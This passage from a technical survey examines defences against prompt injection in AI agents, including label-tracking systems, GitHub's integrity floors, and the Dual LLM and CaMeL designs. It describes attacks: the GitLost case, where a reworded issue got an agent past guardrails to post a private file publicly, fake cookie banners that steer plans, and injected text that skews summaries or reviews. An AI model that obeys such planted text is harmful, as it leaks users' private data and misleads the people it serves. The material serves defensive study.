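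Of 20 agent conversations where an upgrade was possible, the method found it in 17 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. Asking the model which documents had influenced it worked in 9 with the small model and 16 with the large one. These models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better with either method. In a harder test with pairs of news articles, the small model upgraded 57 per cent of the answers it could have. In 23 per cent of its proposed upgrades, it had left out an article that the answer needed. The method adds little computation with two levels, but with many incomparable labels the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

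For the mailbox assistant, this would solve the problem of the harmless newsletter. A summary of the nine trusted emails would be nearly the same as a summary of all ten, so the assistant could send it. The method would not help if the tenth email were a new client's question, because the summary could become trusted only by leaving the question out. Siddiqui and colleagues address creep caused by irrelevant text, but most harmful creep comes from text the user wanted the agent to read.

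*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence directly and keeps the original answer. The method slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how much the next-word probabilities shift. In the paper's example, an applicant's CV tells a hiring agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the neutral text. The method flagged nearly all the harmful flows in three agent benchmarks, and scores from a small model carried over to models up to 200 times larger.

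A computer-checked proof shows that the score does not understate the true influence, but only for small changes around one particular prompt and under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. An attacker can write an entirely different email. Almost any passage also has a little effect on what follows, so someone has to choose a threshold for what counts as influence. If a system removed the labels of low-scoring passages and kept the answer, an error in the estimate would leave a trusted label on an answer that a stranger had influenced. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid that risk by generating a second answer, which takes extra computation.

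### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the stored data that agree on everything public and may differ in their secrets, written d₁ =_L d₂. Take a run that starts from d₁, and let g stand for the changes its tool calls make to the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

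If the program repeated the same steps on the other data, the public results would be the same, so the steps do not carry secrets into public places. The integrity version replaces secrets with untrusted data and public results with trusted data.

The words "the same steps" are the weakness, because starting from d₂ the model might have chosen different tool calls, and an outsider who can see its calls may learn something from the choice. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier an update every Friday, but one week it reads a confidential email and sends nothing. The supplier can draw conclusions from the missing update, even though no secret text has left the mailbox.

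The loop covers part of this, because a tool call inherits the context's label even when its arguments look harmless. The check therefore detects any consequential call that a stranger's email causes. The email can still affect calls that the policy treats as inconsequential, and it can prevent calls. Under a floating level, anyone who can get the assistant to read an email can stop it from sending mail for the rest of the run.

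A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out these indirect flows as well. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would ban nearly all publicly visible tool calls after any call that might have read a secret. They judge explicit secrecy to be enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it doesn't cover leaks through clues such as timing.

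Other designs cover more of the indirect flows by making the agent's choices visible. In *SPA* (2026), the model writes its plan as a small program, and a verifier checks the plan before it runs. The verifier keeps an extra label, pc, for the conditions that led to the current step. A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ gets the label

pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where λ(x) is the label of x. If the plan is to send a message only when a stranger's email mentions a meeting, the sending step gets U, even if the message and the recipient are fixed in advance. This works because the branch is written down. In the ordinary loop, the model makes the same decision internally, and only the label on the whole context reflects it.

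### Labels in working software

Microsoft has put parts of this design into software that developers can try. Much of it relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. MCP messages have a metadata field, `_meta`, which programs that don't understand its contents can ignore. Microsoft uses it to carry labels. For example, a mail tool might return this alongside its results:

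```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$":           { "confidentiality": ["user"], "integrity": "untrusted" },
    "$.emails[0]": { "confidentiality": ["user"], "integrity": "trusted" }
  }
}
```

The `$` stands for the whole result, and the longer path picks out the first email. A label applies to everything inside the item it names, except parts with their own labels. A server can also publish a policy for each tool, specifying whether the agent's program should allow a call, deny it or ask the user.

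GitHub's MCP server can now return such labels, and an experimental mode in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, uses them. Developers turn the mode on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. The agent's program then keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every call. The mode enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools and does not yet support other MCP servers.

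The mode is meant to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding agents. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one, and the agent, which can read both, posts the answer publicly. Under Microsoft's policy, an agent whose context is both untrusted and private cannot post publicly. An agent that has read only public material can still post without asking, so a stranger might get it to post a misleading comment. This policy is laxer than the mailbox assistant's, which blocks every consequential action from an untrusted context, so the agent can do far more.

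In May 2026, Microsoft added a FIDES module, also experimental, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers mark each tool with the highest confidentiality it accepts and whether it accepts untrusted input. In its example, a malicious issue contains instructions for an agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post the contents in a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes its context private, so the module blocks the comment. By default, the module also keeps untrusted results away from the main model.

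Microsoft acknowledges that if the main model reads one untrusted issue, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the issue. It is considering letting labels fade when the program compacts a long conversation. That would be safe only if the compacted version kept nothing derived from the issue.

### When a tool supplies no label

All of these checks depend on labels that someone has to assign. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that company mail servers already mark messages from outside, which is enough to separate the stranger's email from the nine colleagues'. Where no such label exists, a tool's developer has to choose one, and the choice can be crude. GitHub's server labels everything in a public repository untrusted and everything in a private one trusted. A customer's complaint that an employee pastes into a private issue is therefore labeled trusted, and a maintainer's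 own notes in her public repository are labeled untrusted.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that taint tracking fails once data passes through a tool whose workings the program can't inspect, because every transformation has to carry the labels along. Their system instead records the origin of each argument and output field at the tool's boundary. Microsoft's MCP post suggests the simpler fallback of assuming that every argument of a call may have flowed into its result.

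The Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, as Narisetty and colleagues also observed. If a developer adds a web search to the mailbox assistant and forgets the label, the assistant can read a stranger's page and then send email without triggering an error. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would break some working agents, but developers notice a blocked call much sooner than a missing check.

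Other designs already take the stricter approach. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label available, and Santos-Grueiro's system rejects any call that depends on data of unknown origin. Microsoft proposes inferring labels for unlabelled MCP tools from existing descriptions, so that results from any tool that reaches the open internet count as untrusted.

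### Rereading saved files and memory

An agent may save a web page to a file and open the file in a later conversation. If the page's label existed only in the first conversation, the agent would read a stranger's text as its own notes. *SPA* deals with this by storing a label with every saved item, and Santos-Grueiro treats memories and summaries as untrusted if untrusted text influenced them.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply this to ordinary files. Their system, from Microsoft, monitors the commands an agent runs on a computer. Each command gets the join of the labels on the agent's context, every file it opens and every server it contacts. Flowsh puts that label on each file the command changes, in a part of the file's record that the command cannot alter. The label stays with the file in later sessions, even if a command reaches the file by another name.

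A file without a label gets a default that the user sets. In the published example, the default is untrusted and readable only by the user. This avoids a problem in Windows, where a copy of a stranger's document lost its low label and was treated as medium integrity. However, documents the user wrote also start out untrusted.

Flowsh deliberately errs toward labels that are too restrictive. It treats opening a file as reading all of it. A file that a command reads at the end affects the labels of files the command wrote earlier. If the monitor loses track of what a command opened, the command gets the most restrictive label. Each file also has a single label for all its contents, and that label can only become more restrictive. If an agent keeps its notes in one file and adds a line from a stranger's web page, the whole file becomes untrusted, including everything the user dictated earlier.

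## Keeping low-integrity content out of a run

A fixed floor is a minimum integrity level for everything a run reads. It is appealing because a run that never reads a stranger's text keeps its integrity level to the end, and the notes it saves stay clean for the next run. GitHub uses such a floor in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool that runs coding agents on routine jobs such as sorting bug reports and writing tests. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub released the tool for general use on 28 October 2026.

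A project's maintainers describe a job in plain English in a text file. A short header in the file sets the event that starts a run, the agent's permissions and, if they choose one, the floor.

### How GitHub ranks what an agent reads

Outsiders can send a public project three main kinds of text. Issues report bugs or ask for features, pull requests propose changes to the code, and comments can go on either. When a maintainer accepts a pull request, she merges it into the project's main branch, the official copy of the code. GitHub sets an item's level by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has merged it:

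| Level | What gets it |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and any change in the main branch, whoever wrote it |
| approved | Items from the project's owners, members and collaborators; items from trusted bots; pull requests made inside a public project rather than from an outside copy; everything in a private repository |
| unapproved | Items from past contributors and first-time contributors |
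| none | Everything else, including items from people with no tie to the project |
| blocked | Items from users the maintainers have blocked |

The top four can serve as floors. A floor of "none" lets in everything except blocked items.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the levels depend on an author's relationship to the project rather than on what an item says. Attackers can reword a malicious instruction until a text filter misses it, but rewording doesn't make them members of the project. Tightening the filter also blocks some harmless comments.

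The agent reads GitHub only through a gateway, a separate program that handles its tool calls. Suppose it asks for the list of open issues:

1. The gateway fetches the list from GitHub.
2. A component called a guard, which knows GitHub's rules about authors and merging, labels each issue.
3. A reference monitor compares each label with the floor.
4. The gateway removes the issues that fall short and passes the rest to the agent.

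In GitHub's version, a label is a set of strings. An item passes if its set contains every string in the run's minimum set. The monitor does not need to interpret the strings, so GitHub can write guards for other services, such as Slack, without changing the monitor.

The gateway's filtering is close to Biba's strict rule against reading less trusted data, except that the agent gets a shorter list instead of an error. An agent that counts the week's bug reports may therefore report too few, with no sign that any are missing. The gateway logs each item it removes, with its author and the reason for removal, so a maintainer who suspects a gap can check the log.

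The floor also stops strangers from disabling the agent's tools by getting it to read something, as they can under a floating level.

### One triage run at two floors

Suppose an agent for a public project sorts new issues every morning and lists the urgent ones. Four arrive overnight:

| Issue | Author | Level | Floor "approved" | Floor "unapproved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail on the latest Windows | A project member | approved | Seen | Seen |
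| Saving a large file deletes it | Someone who contributed code last year | unapproved | Removed | Seen |
| The login page accepts old passwords | A user with no tie to the project | none | Removed | Removed |
| Instructions telling the agent to mark every other issue as trivial | A new account with no tie to the project | none | Removed | Removed |

At "approved", the agent sees only the issue that the team wrote. It misses two serious bugs, and the morning's list contains only a failing test. At "unapproved", it also finds the bug that deletes files.

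Both runs miss the login bug. Many people who report problems with a program have never written code for it, so this is a large gap for a job meant to collect user reports. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for community triage, which works best when a project's bug reports come from regular contributors.

A floor of "none" would let in both the login report and the malicious issue, because the two authors have the same relationship to the project. GitHub recommends that floor for jobs such as spam detection, and advises maintainers to review the results before applying them. Even a floor of "unapproved" keeps out only attackers who make no effort, since an attacker can become a contributor by getting a spelling correction accepted.

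For agents that review or change code, GitHub recommends the "merged" or "approved" integrity level. Excluding lower-integrity content affects these agents less because most of what they need is already in the project.

### Raising and lowering single items

A maintainer who spots the login report can let it through without changing the floor. There are three ways to do this:

- She can add its author to a list of trusted users, which raises everything that person writes to "approved".
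- She can put an approval tag on the issue. GitHub calls these tags labels, but they are the visible kind that people use to sort issues.
- She can react to it with a thumbs-up or a heart, if the project has turned this feature on.

All three are endorsements. Maintainers can also lower an item with a refusal tag or a thumbs-down, or block its author altogether. When several of these apply, the gateway uses the first rule that matches:

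1. If the author is blocked, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal tag, its level is "none".
3. If the author is trusted or the item has an approval tag, its level is "approved", or "merged" if it was already there.
4. Otherwise, the item keeps its original level.

According to GitHub Next, an approving reaction raises an item's integrity level, as an approval tag does. A disapproving reaction overrides any approval, and a block overrides everything. When two maintainers disagree, the item stays hidden, because wrongly hiding an item is safer than wrongly showing it.

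Reactions count only if the person reacting has a high enough level, "approved" by default, but the rule for tags checks only that the tag is present. Strangers cannot normally tag issues on GitHub, but an agent can if its workflow allows it. Suppose the triage agent has no floor and may apply any tag. The malicious issue could cause it to add the approval tag, and a code-writing agent with a floor of "approved" would then read the issue as trusted. Maintainers need to prevent agents from applying approval tags if their own floor is lower than the level those tags grant.

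Editing is another weak point, because an issue's author can change the text after the issue is approved, and GitHub's published rules do not withdraw the approval when that happens.

Scripts that run before the agent starts get only part of this protection. The gateway applies the floor to their GitHub requests but does not use the lists of blocked and trusted users or the two kinds of tag. A setup script can therefore read a blocked user's comment if the comment's original level meets the floor.

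Many maintainers will never change these settings, so the defaults matter a lot. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March describes a release that set the default floor at "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private and internal ones. Within a week, GitHub had to close a gap. Its *Weekly Update* (2026) for 23 March explains that public repositories had been exempt from the floor if their workflows logged in through a GitHub App, which is one way to give software access to an account.

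### What "approved" and "merged" take for granted

GitHub treats everything in a private repository as "approved" because only people the owner has let in can post there. As with the labels from GitHub's MCP server, outside text is therefore trusted if one of those people pastes it in. Anything a program posts is trusted too. For example, a company's software might automatically open an issue whenever a customer's copy crashes. If the crash report includes a file name that the customer chose, the customer has written part of an "approved" issue.

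Changing the floor does little to help. If a maintainer sets it to "approved" in a private repository, the gateway removes only items that someone has blocked or refused, because everything else already qualifies. The next level up, "merged", would leave a triage agent with no issues to process, because issues can't be merged.

Trusted bots raise the same problem in public repositories. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, proposes updates to a project's third-party packages. It copies the packages' release notes, which strangers write, into its pull requests. The gateway gives the whole pull request, including those notes, the bot's integrity level.

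The "merged" level relies on the maintainer who accepted the change. This is probably the best check GitHub has, because someone on the project took responsibility for the code. However, reviewers mostly look for code that doesn't work or that could harm the people who run it, so they may miss a sentence aimed at an AI agent deep in a long file of test data. The level also covers the pull request itself, so a stranger's description of the change becomes "merged" along with the code, even though the reviewer may have only skimmed it.

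GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments at "approved". The floor also applies only to content from GitHub. If a run may visit websites, a stranger's web page can reach the model even at a floor of "merged", and the maintainers have to rely on the network firewall to limit which sites the run can visit.

### Safe outputs

Unlike FIDES, GitHub handles reading and writing separately. The floor limits what the agent reads, and a system called safe outputs limits what it can change. The workflow's author sets both, so she is responsible for giving a run that reads strangers' issues fewer powers than one that reads only merged code.

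GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the company designed the system assuming that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The agent has read-only access to GitHub. To post a comment, it calls a tool that writes the request to a file. After the agent exits, a separate job with write permission reads the file. This job checks that the author allowed each type of change and that the agent stayed within its limit, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes secrets and unwanted web links from the text, then makes the changes that pass.

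GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) adds a check on where the changes go. By default, a comment goes on the issue that started the run, and the agent can choose a different issue only if the author has allowed it. A preview mode shows the changes without making them.

These checks limit the damage from a hijacked agent. If the triage agent may tag at most five issues, an attacker can use the malicious issue to get no more than five real bugs marked as trivial. But the job that applies the tags cannot detect that a stranger chose them. The specification acknowledges that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is still inappropriate.

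The specification does use integrity levels for an agent's saved memory. Each level has its own branch of the memory store, and only runs at that level can write to it. A triage run with a floor of "none" therefore can't leave a note in the memory of a run that reads only merged code. Unlike Flowsh, GitHub labels the memory by the floor of the run that wrote it. This is simpler and avoids label creep, but a label based only on the floor can be wrong. If a run with a floor of "merged" saves something from a website, the note still goes into the "merged" branch.

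Maintainers can also bypass safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission, or custom jobs that maintainers add. The project's introduction, GitHub's *gh aw*, recommends reviewing a workflow's permissions, tools and network access before deploying it.

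### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security firm Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that made an agent leak a private file. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, disguised as a routine follow-up from a sales executive. Its questions included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, but after some experimenting the researchers found a small wording change that made the request look like part of the ordinary task.

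Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, so no outside organization lost data. Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation. Forkast reports that GitHub did update the documentation to describe the vulnerable setup, but issued no security advisory or public statement.

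Several developers argued that the researchers' settings were at fault. MCP Directory's *GitLost* examines the workflow files Noma published. The header gave the agent read-only access, except that it could post comments. The agent could read the private repository because the researchers had created a token, a kind of password for software, with broad access. GitHub confirms that a workflow needs such a token to read other repositories. The developers have a point, but an organization could easily make the same choice, since one token for everything is less work than a separate one for each repository.

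Safe outputs worked as designed but did not help. The agent posted a comment, which its author had allowed it to do, and nothing compared the comment's text with the private file it came from.

A monitor that enforced confidentiality labels would have blocked the comment, because the file came from a private repository and the comment was public. GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows tracks these labels but does not yet enforce them, and that integrity filtering cannot stop leaks between repositories. Microsoft's policy for the experimental mode in Copilot CLI does cover this case.

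It is less clear whether the integrity floor was in force. The researchers did not set one. The compiled workflow file has a place for the floor, but GitHub fills in the value when a run starts, so the file does not show which floor applied. If it was the default for public repositories, the gateway should have removed any issue from a stranger before the agent could fetch it. But an issue opened by the repository's owner counts as "approved", and Noma was testing on its own repositories, so the floor may have been on and correctly let the issue through. The floor would also have made no difference if the issue's text reached the model by some route other than the gateway.

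Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but someone in the organization, or one of its automated jobs, would also have had to assign the issue. The test is good evidence of what can happen once hostile text reaches an agent with too much access, but weak evidence that a stranger could get past the default floor.

However, the default floor protects a project only while its agent ignores content from strangers. A company that wants an agent to answer questions from the public has to lower the floor to "none" and then rely on the agent's other limits. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma's advice includes giving agents the least access they need and restricting what they can post publicly. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private file.

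## Splitting a task between a privileged and a quarantined model

An agent that answers questions from the public cannot block text from strangers. The remaining design for the mailbox assistant accepts that text but divides the work between two models.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, written in ordinary code, runs the tools, stores the results and gives each model only what it is allowed to see. Willison expects the quarantined model to "go rogue at any moment", so the design does not rely on it to resist an attack.

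The planner refers to untrusted text by the names of variables. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to her manager. One of the three is the stranger's malicious email. The planner makes three calls:

```
$VAR1 = read_emails(number=3)
$VAR2 = quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", $VAR1)
send_message(to=manager, message=$VAR2)
```

Between the calls, the controller does most of the work:

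1. The controller gives the planner the user's request, and the planner requests `read_emails`.
2. The controller fetches the emails and stores them as `$VAR1`. It tells the planner that `$VAR1` exists, but not what it contains.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller replaces the name with the emails and sends them to the quarantined model, which now reads the stranger's instruction. The model may try to obey, but without tools it can only write text.
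5. The controller stores that text as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
6. The planner requests `send_message` with the manager's address and `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the summary and sends the email.

The planner chose every call and the recipient without seeing anything the stranger wrote, so the choice of tool and the address are labeled T. The summary is labeled U, so the split helps only if the policy accepts an untrusted message body.

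The split also fails if the quarantined model's text reaches the privileged model. A malicious email can make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output, and running that output through another model does not remove the attack. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list.

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence that breaks this rule. Its quarantined model writes a sanitized summary, which the planner reads instead of the original. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out web addresses from untrusted sources and anything that looks like a command. The defence therefore depends on the one model that reads the attacker's text following its instructions.

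Willison called the pattern "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner wastes the whole effort. An attacker can also trick the user without any tool call. For example, a summary on her screen might contain an encoded copy of her emails and instructions to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

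The quarantined model often has to supply more than the body of a message. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner is not allowed to read the notes, so it gets the address from the quarantined model. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the planner then sends the document there.

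The researchers' own system, CaMeL, is the subject of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads the data. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
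name     = ask_quarantined("document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_message(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records that `address` came from `notes`. It gives each value tags, called capabilities, which record the value's source and who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that its policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. A policy for `send_message` could allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and ask her about any others. An attacker might instead leave Bob's address alone and change the name of the document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) notes that a policy can also stop an email from sharing a confidential document with someone who isn't allowed to read it. But if Bob is allowed to read both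 documents, that policy won't stop the email from sharing the wrong one.

The design also has a privacy benefit. CaMeL's planner needs only the user's request, so the company that runs the planner never sees the user's emails. Reading the emails is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer might be able to do it.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test small models of these designs. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys injected text. A leak is anything the attacker can learn from the real agent but not from the reference. In the test case, the plan reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. The results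 depend on how the system uses tags:

- Without tags, the email cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply.
- With tags, the reply counts as private because the notes were among its inputs, and the monitor refuses to send it. This stops the leak, but it also stops an honest reply.
- If the plan instead sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, the tags do not help. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, and the attacker can use them to learn a fact about the notes.

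CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them. Its designers meant it to close this last gap, but Dongol did not model it. A better plan would also have avoided the trouble in the first two cases. The honest reply depended only on the email, so the planner did not need to give the quarantined model the notes.

### FIDES hides only what would lower the label

CaMeL's planner sees none of the data that the tools return. FIDES, whose conversation labels work as a floating level, lets its planner see more. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each part with the label of the context:

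```
show_or_hide(value, label):
    if label ⋢ context_label:
        store the value in a new variable
        show the planner the variable's name
    else if the value has parts:
        apply the same rule to each part
    else:
        show the planner the value
```

The symbol ⋢ means that the value's label is not at or below the context's label, so adding the value would lower the context's integrity. Of the ten project emails, the planner reads the nine from colleagues in full. For the stranger's email, it may see an authenticated sender's address, followed by a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text, so the planner's context stays at T.

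As Foerster and colleagues explain, the FIDES planner also chooses one step at a time, whereas the CaMeL planner writes the whole program at the start. FIDES can therefore react to trusted data. If a colleague emails a request to send the summary to the whole team, the FIDES planner can read the request and add the recipients. A CaMeL program can do so only if it already includes a step that checks for such requests.

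The planner can open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but this lowers the planner's context to the variable's level. FIDES then stops hiding other data at that level from the planner, because hiding it would no longer protect anything. The policy check before each call is therefore still essential to stop a planner that has opened the stranger's email from calling `send_message`.

Hiding some fields can also lead the planner to act on partial evidence. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user asked the assistant to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. This counted as a success in the test, and no policy forbade it. But the description might have shown that the payment was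 her rent.

### Giving the untrusted side some tools

A quarantined model with no tools can read only what the planner gives it. If a web page refers to another page, the model cannot fetch the second page. Two other designs relax this restriction.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that gives a trusted and an untrusted agent separate access tokens for services such as Google Drive. The trusted agent's token carries all the rights the user has granted, while the untrusted agent's token carries none by default. A developer can allow the untrusted agent harmless tools such as web search, or access to a single folder. If an attacker takes over the untrusted agent and requests a file its token does not cover, the file service can refuse.

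As in the Dual LLM pattern, the trusted agent sees only names for untrusted data, such as `#DATA0`. To learn more, it sends the untrusted agent a question and a format for the answer. The answer comes back under a new name. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the untrusted agent, which sees no private data except what the trusted agent passes to it.

The system then checks how the trusted agent uses the names. If an untrusted value appears in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not have made itself, it alerts the user. In Kim and colleagues' example, a user wants a summary of the news emailed to Alice, and the search returns a fake article with phishing links. The system stops before sending the email and shows the user the text and its source. By default, it would interrupt the mailbox assistant in the same way before every summary of outside email. It also raises an alert when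 a reply to the user contains untrusted data, whereas FIDES allows such replies. Trusting nothing would cause frequent alerts, so users and developers can mark particular sources as trusted.

*Language-Based Agent Control* abandons the idea that a model must have no tools if it reads untrusted text. Its agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose types can state what a program is allowed to do. The system checks each program before running it and rejects any that does not fit the permitted type. A program can also start a subagent with its own floating label:

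1. The main agent starts a subagent to write a message based on a web page.
2. The subagent reads the page, and its integrity falls to the level of the website, but it can still use tools that accept that level.
3. It returns the message in a sealed, labelled package. The main agent passes the package to a `sendDM` tool without opening it, and the tool checks the recipient and the message against the policy.

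This applies the low-water mark rule again, but only the subagent loses privileges. The main agent keeps its original level as long as it does not read the package's contents. In one test, the researchers made sure subagents obeyed the attacker's text, and the policies still blocked every attack.

### When the data has to shape the plan

All of these designs work best when the planner can choose its calls without knowing what the data says. Costa and colleagues give this an exact definition. Let D be the set of possible states of the stored data. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, ending with a reply to the user, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if

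⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

In words, at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

A request to send the last three emails to the user in a Slack message is data-independent, because the assistant fetches the emails and passes them on whatever they contain. Checking the same emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event only if there is one, is data-dependent, because the content of the emails determines whether the assistant should call `set_event`.

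A split can still handle the meeting request, because the planner can list the possibilities in advance. A CaMeL program can contain an `if`, and FIDES can pass its planner only a yes or no from the quarantined model. However, whoever wrote the emails then has some control over which branch runs.

Foerster and colleagues tested the limits of this approach by adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every click. CaMeL's planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a program that covers whatever might happen, such as a cookie banner appearing or a click failing. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with ordinary tools such as email. About half of the steps in the longer plans were for situations that did not arise.

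Foerster and colleagues then attacked these agents by placing a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for closing cookie banners. The model that read the screen found the fake one, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's website. They call this branch steering because the attacker adds no steps but gets the agent to take a harmful path that the plan already allows. They left out CaMeL's policies because the same click could close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

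The planner cannot list in advance every branch it would need for a request such as "do whatever this email asks." It would have to read the email to choose the steps, which would end its separation from untrusted text. If the quarantined model wrote the steps instead, a model that a stranger may control would be choosing the tool calls.

*Trident* (2026) points out that requests differ in how much of the task they let an email determine. A request to tell Jane that the user will be late leaves nothing for an email to determine. A request to finish the tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the sender and subject but not the tasks. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, and no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants.

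For the middle case, Trident adds another model, which writes the policy. Suppose the user's manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team account. The policy model receives the user's request, the company's standing rules and the list of tools. It does not receive the email or anything the planner requests, so the email cannot cause it to grant more permissions.

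Before the agent reads the email, the policy model selects a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The planner then learns about the email through narrow answers, which ordinary code limits. A line in the email about new bank details for the caterer has no effect, because the account number comes from the company's records. The email can still affect which of the three approved vendors gets paid, and an attacker could raise a $900 invoice to $5,000. The user can prevent much of this by stating a lower limit in her request.

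### What a stranger can still falsify

Even when the planner makes the right tool calls, the stranger can change the content those calls deliver. Costa and colleagues warn that an email could tell the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A false summary would be worse. If one of the three emails is a colleague's warning that the project is two weeks late, the stranger's email could make the model omit the warning and write that the work is on schedule. The manager would receive this summary from the user's own account, with no sign that an outsider had shaped it.

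The stranger can do this because all three emails go into one prompt. If the assistant summarized each email in a separate call, and ordinary code joined the results under the senders' names, the stranger could falsify only the paragraph about the stranger's own email. But the summary would lose any connections between the emails, which a project summary often needs. A policy that requires a trusted message body would block the false summary completely, but it would also prevent the assistant from ever sending a summary of outside email.

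An attacker can also distort a judgement without giving any instructions. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. One paper states that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The agent makes no forbidden tool call, so a monitor has nothing to block.

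They define the missing property, judgement integrity, as follows. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to assess, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be an addition to the data that should make no difference to the right answer, and d ⊕ δ the data with that addition. The agent should always satisfy

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Nobody knows how to guarantee this. A system can prevent untrusted text from influencing the choice of tools, but a model that reviews a paper still has to read it.

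The formula also barely accounts for false information that does matter, such as a false claim that the department head has approved a travel refund. Separating the models does not reveal that the claim is false, so somebody has to check it with another source, such as the department head.

### What each design guarantees

Qu and colleagues combine judgement integrity with three other properties to define what a secure agent should achieve. Instruction integrity means every action traces back to a user instruction. Data flow integrity means the values in tool calls follow rules about where they came from and where they may go. Tool integrity means a tool performs only its declared functions.

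They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, and as offering nothing on the other two. They also name FIDES as an example of strong enforcement of instruction integrity, but they give it no separate rating. They do not rate the original Dual LLM pattern, Prompt Flow Integrity or Language-Based Agent Control. Applying their definitions to all five designs gives roughly this comparison:

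| Design | Instruction integrity | Data flow integrity | Judgement integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
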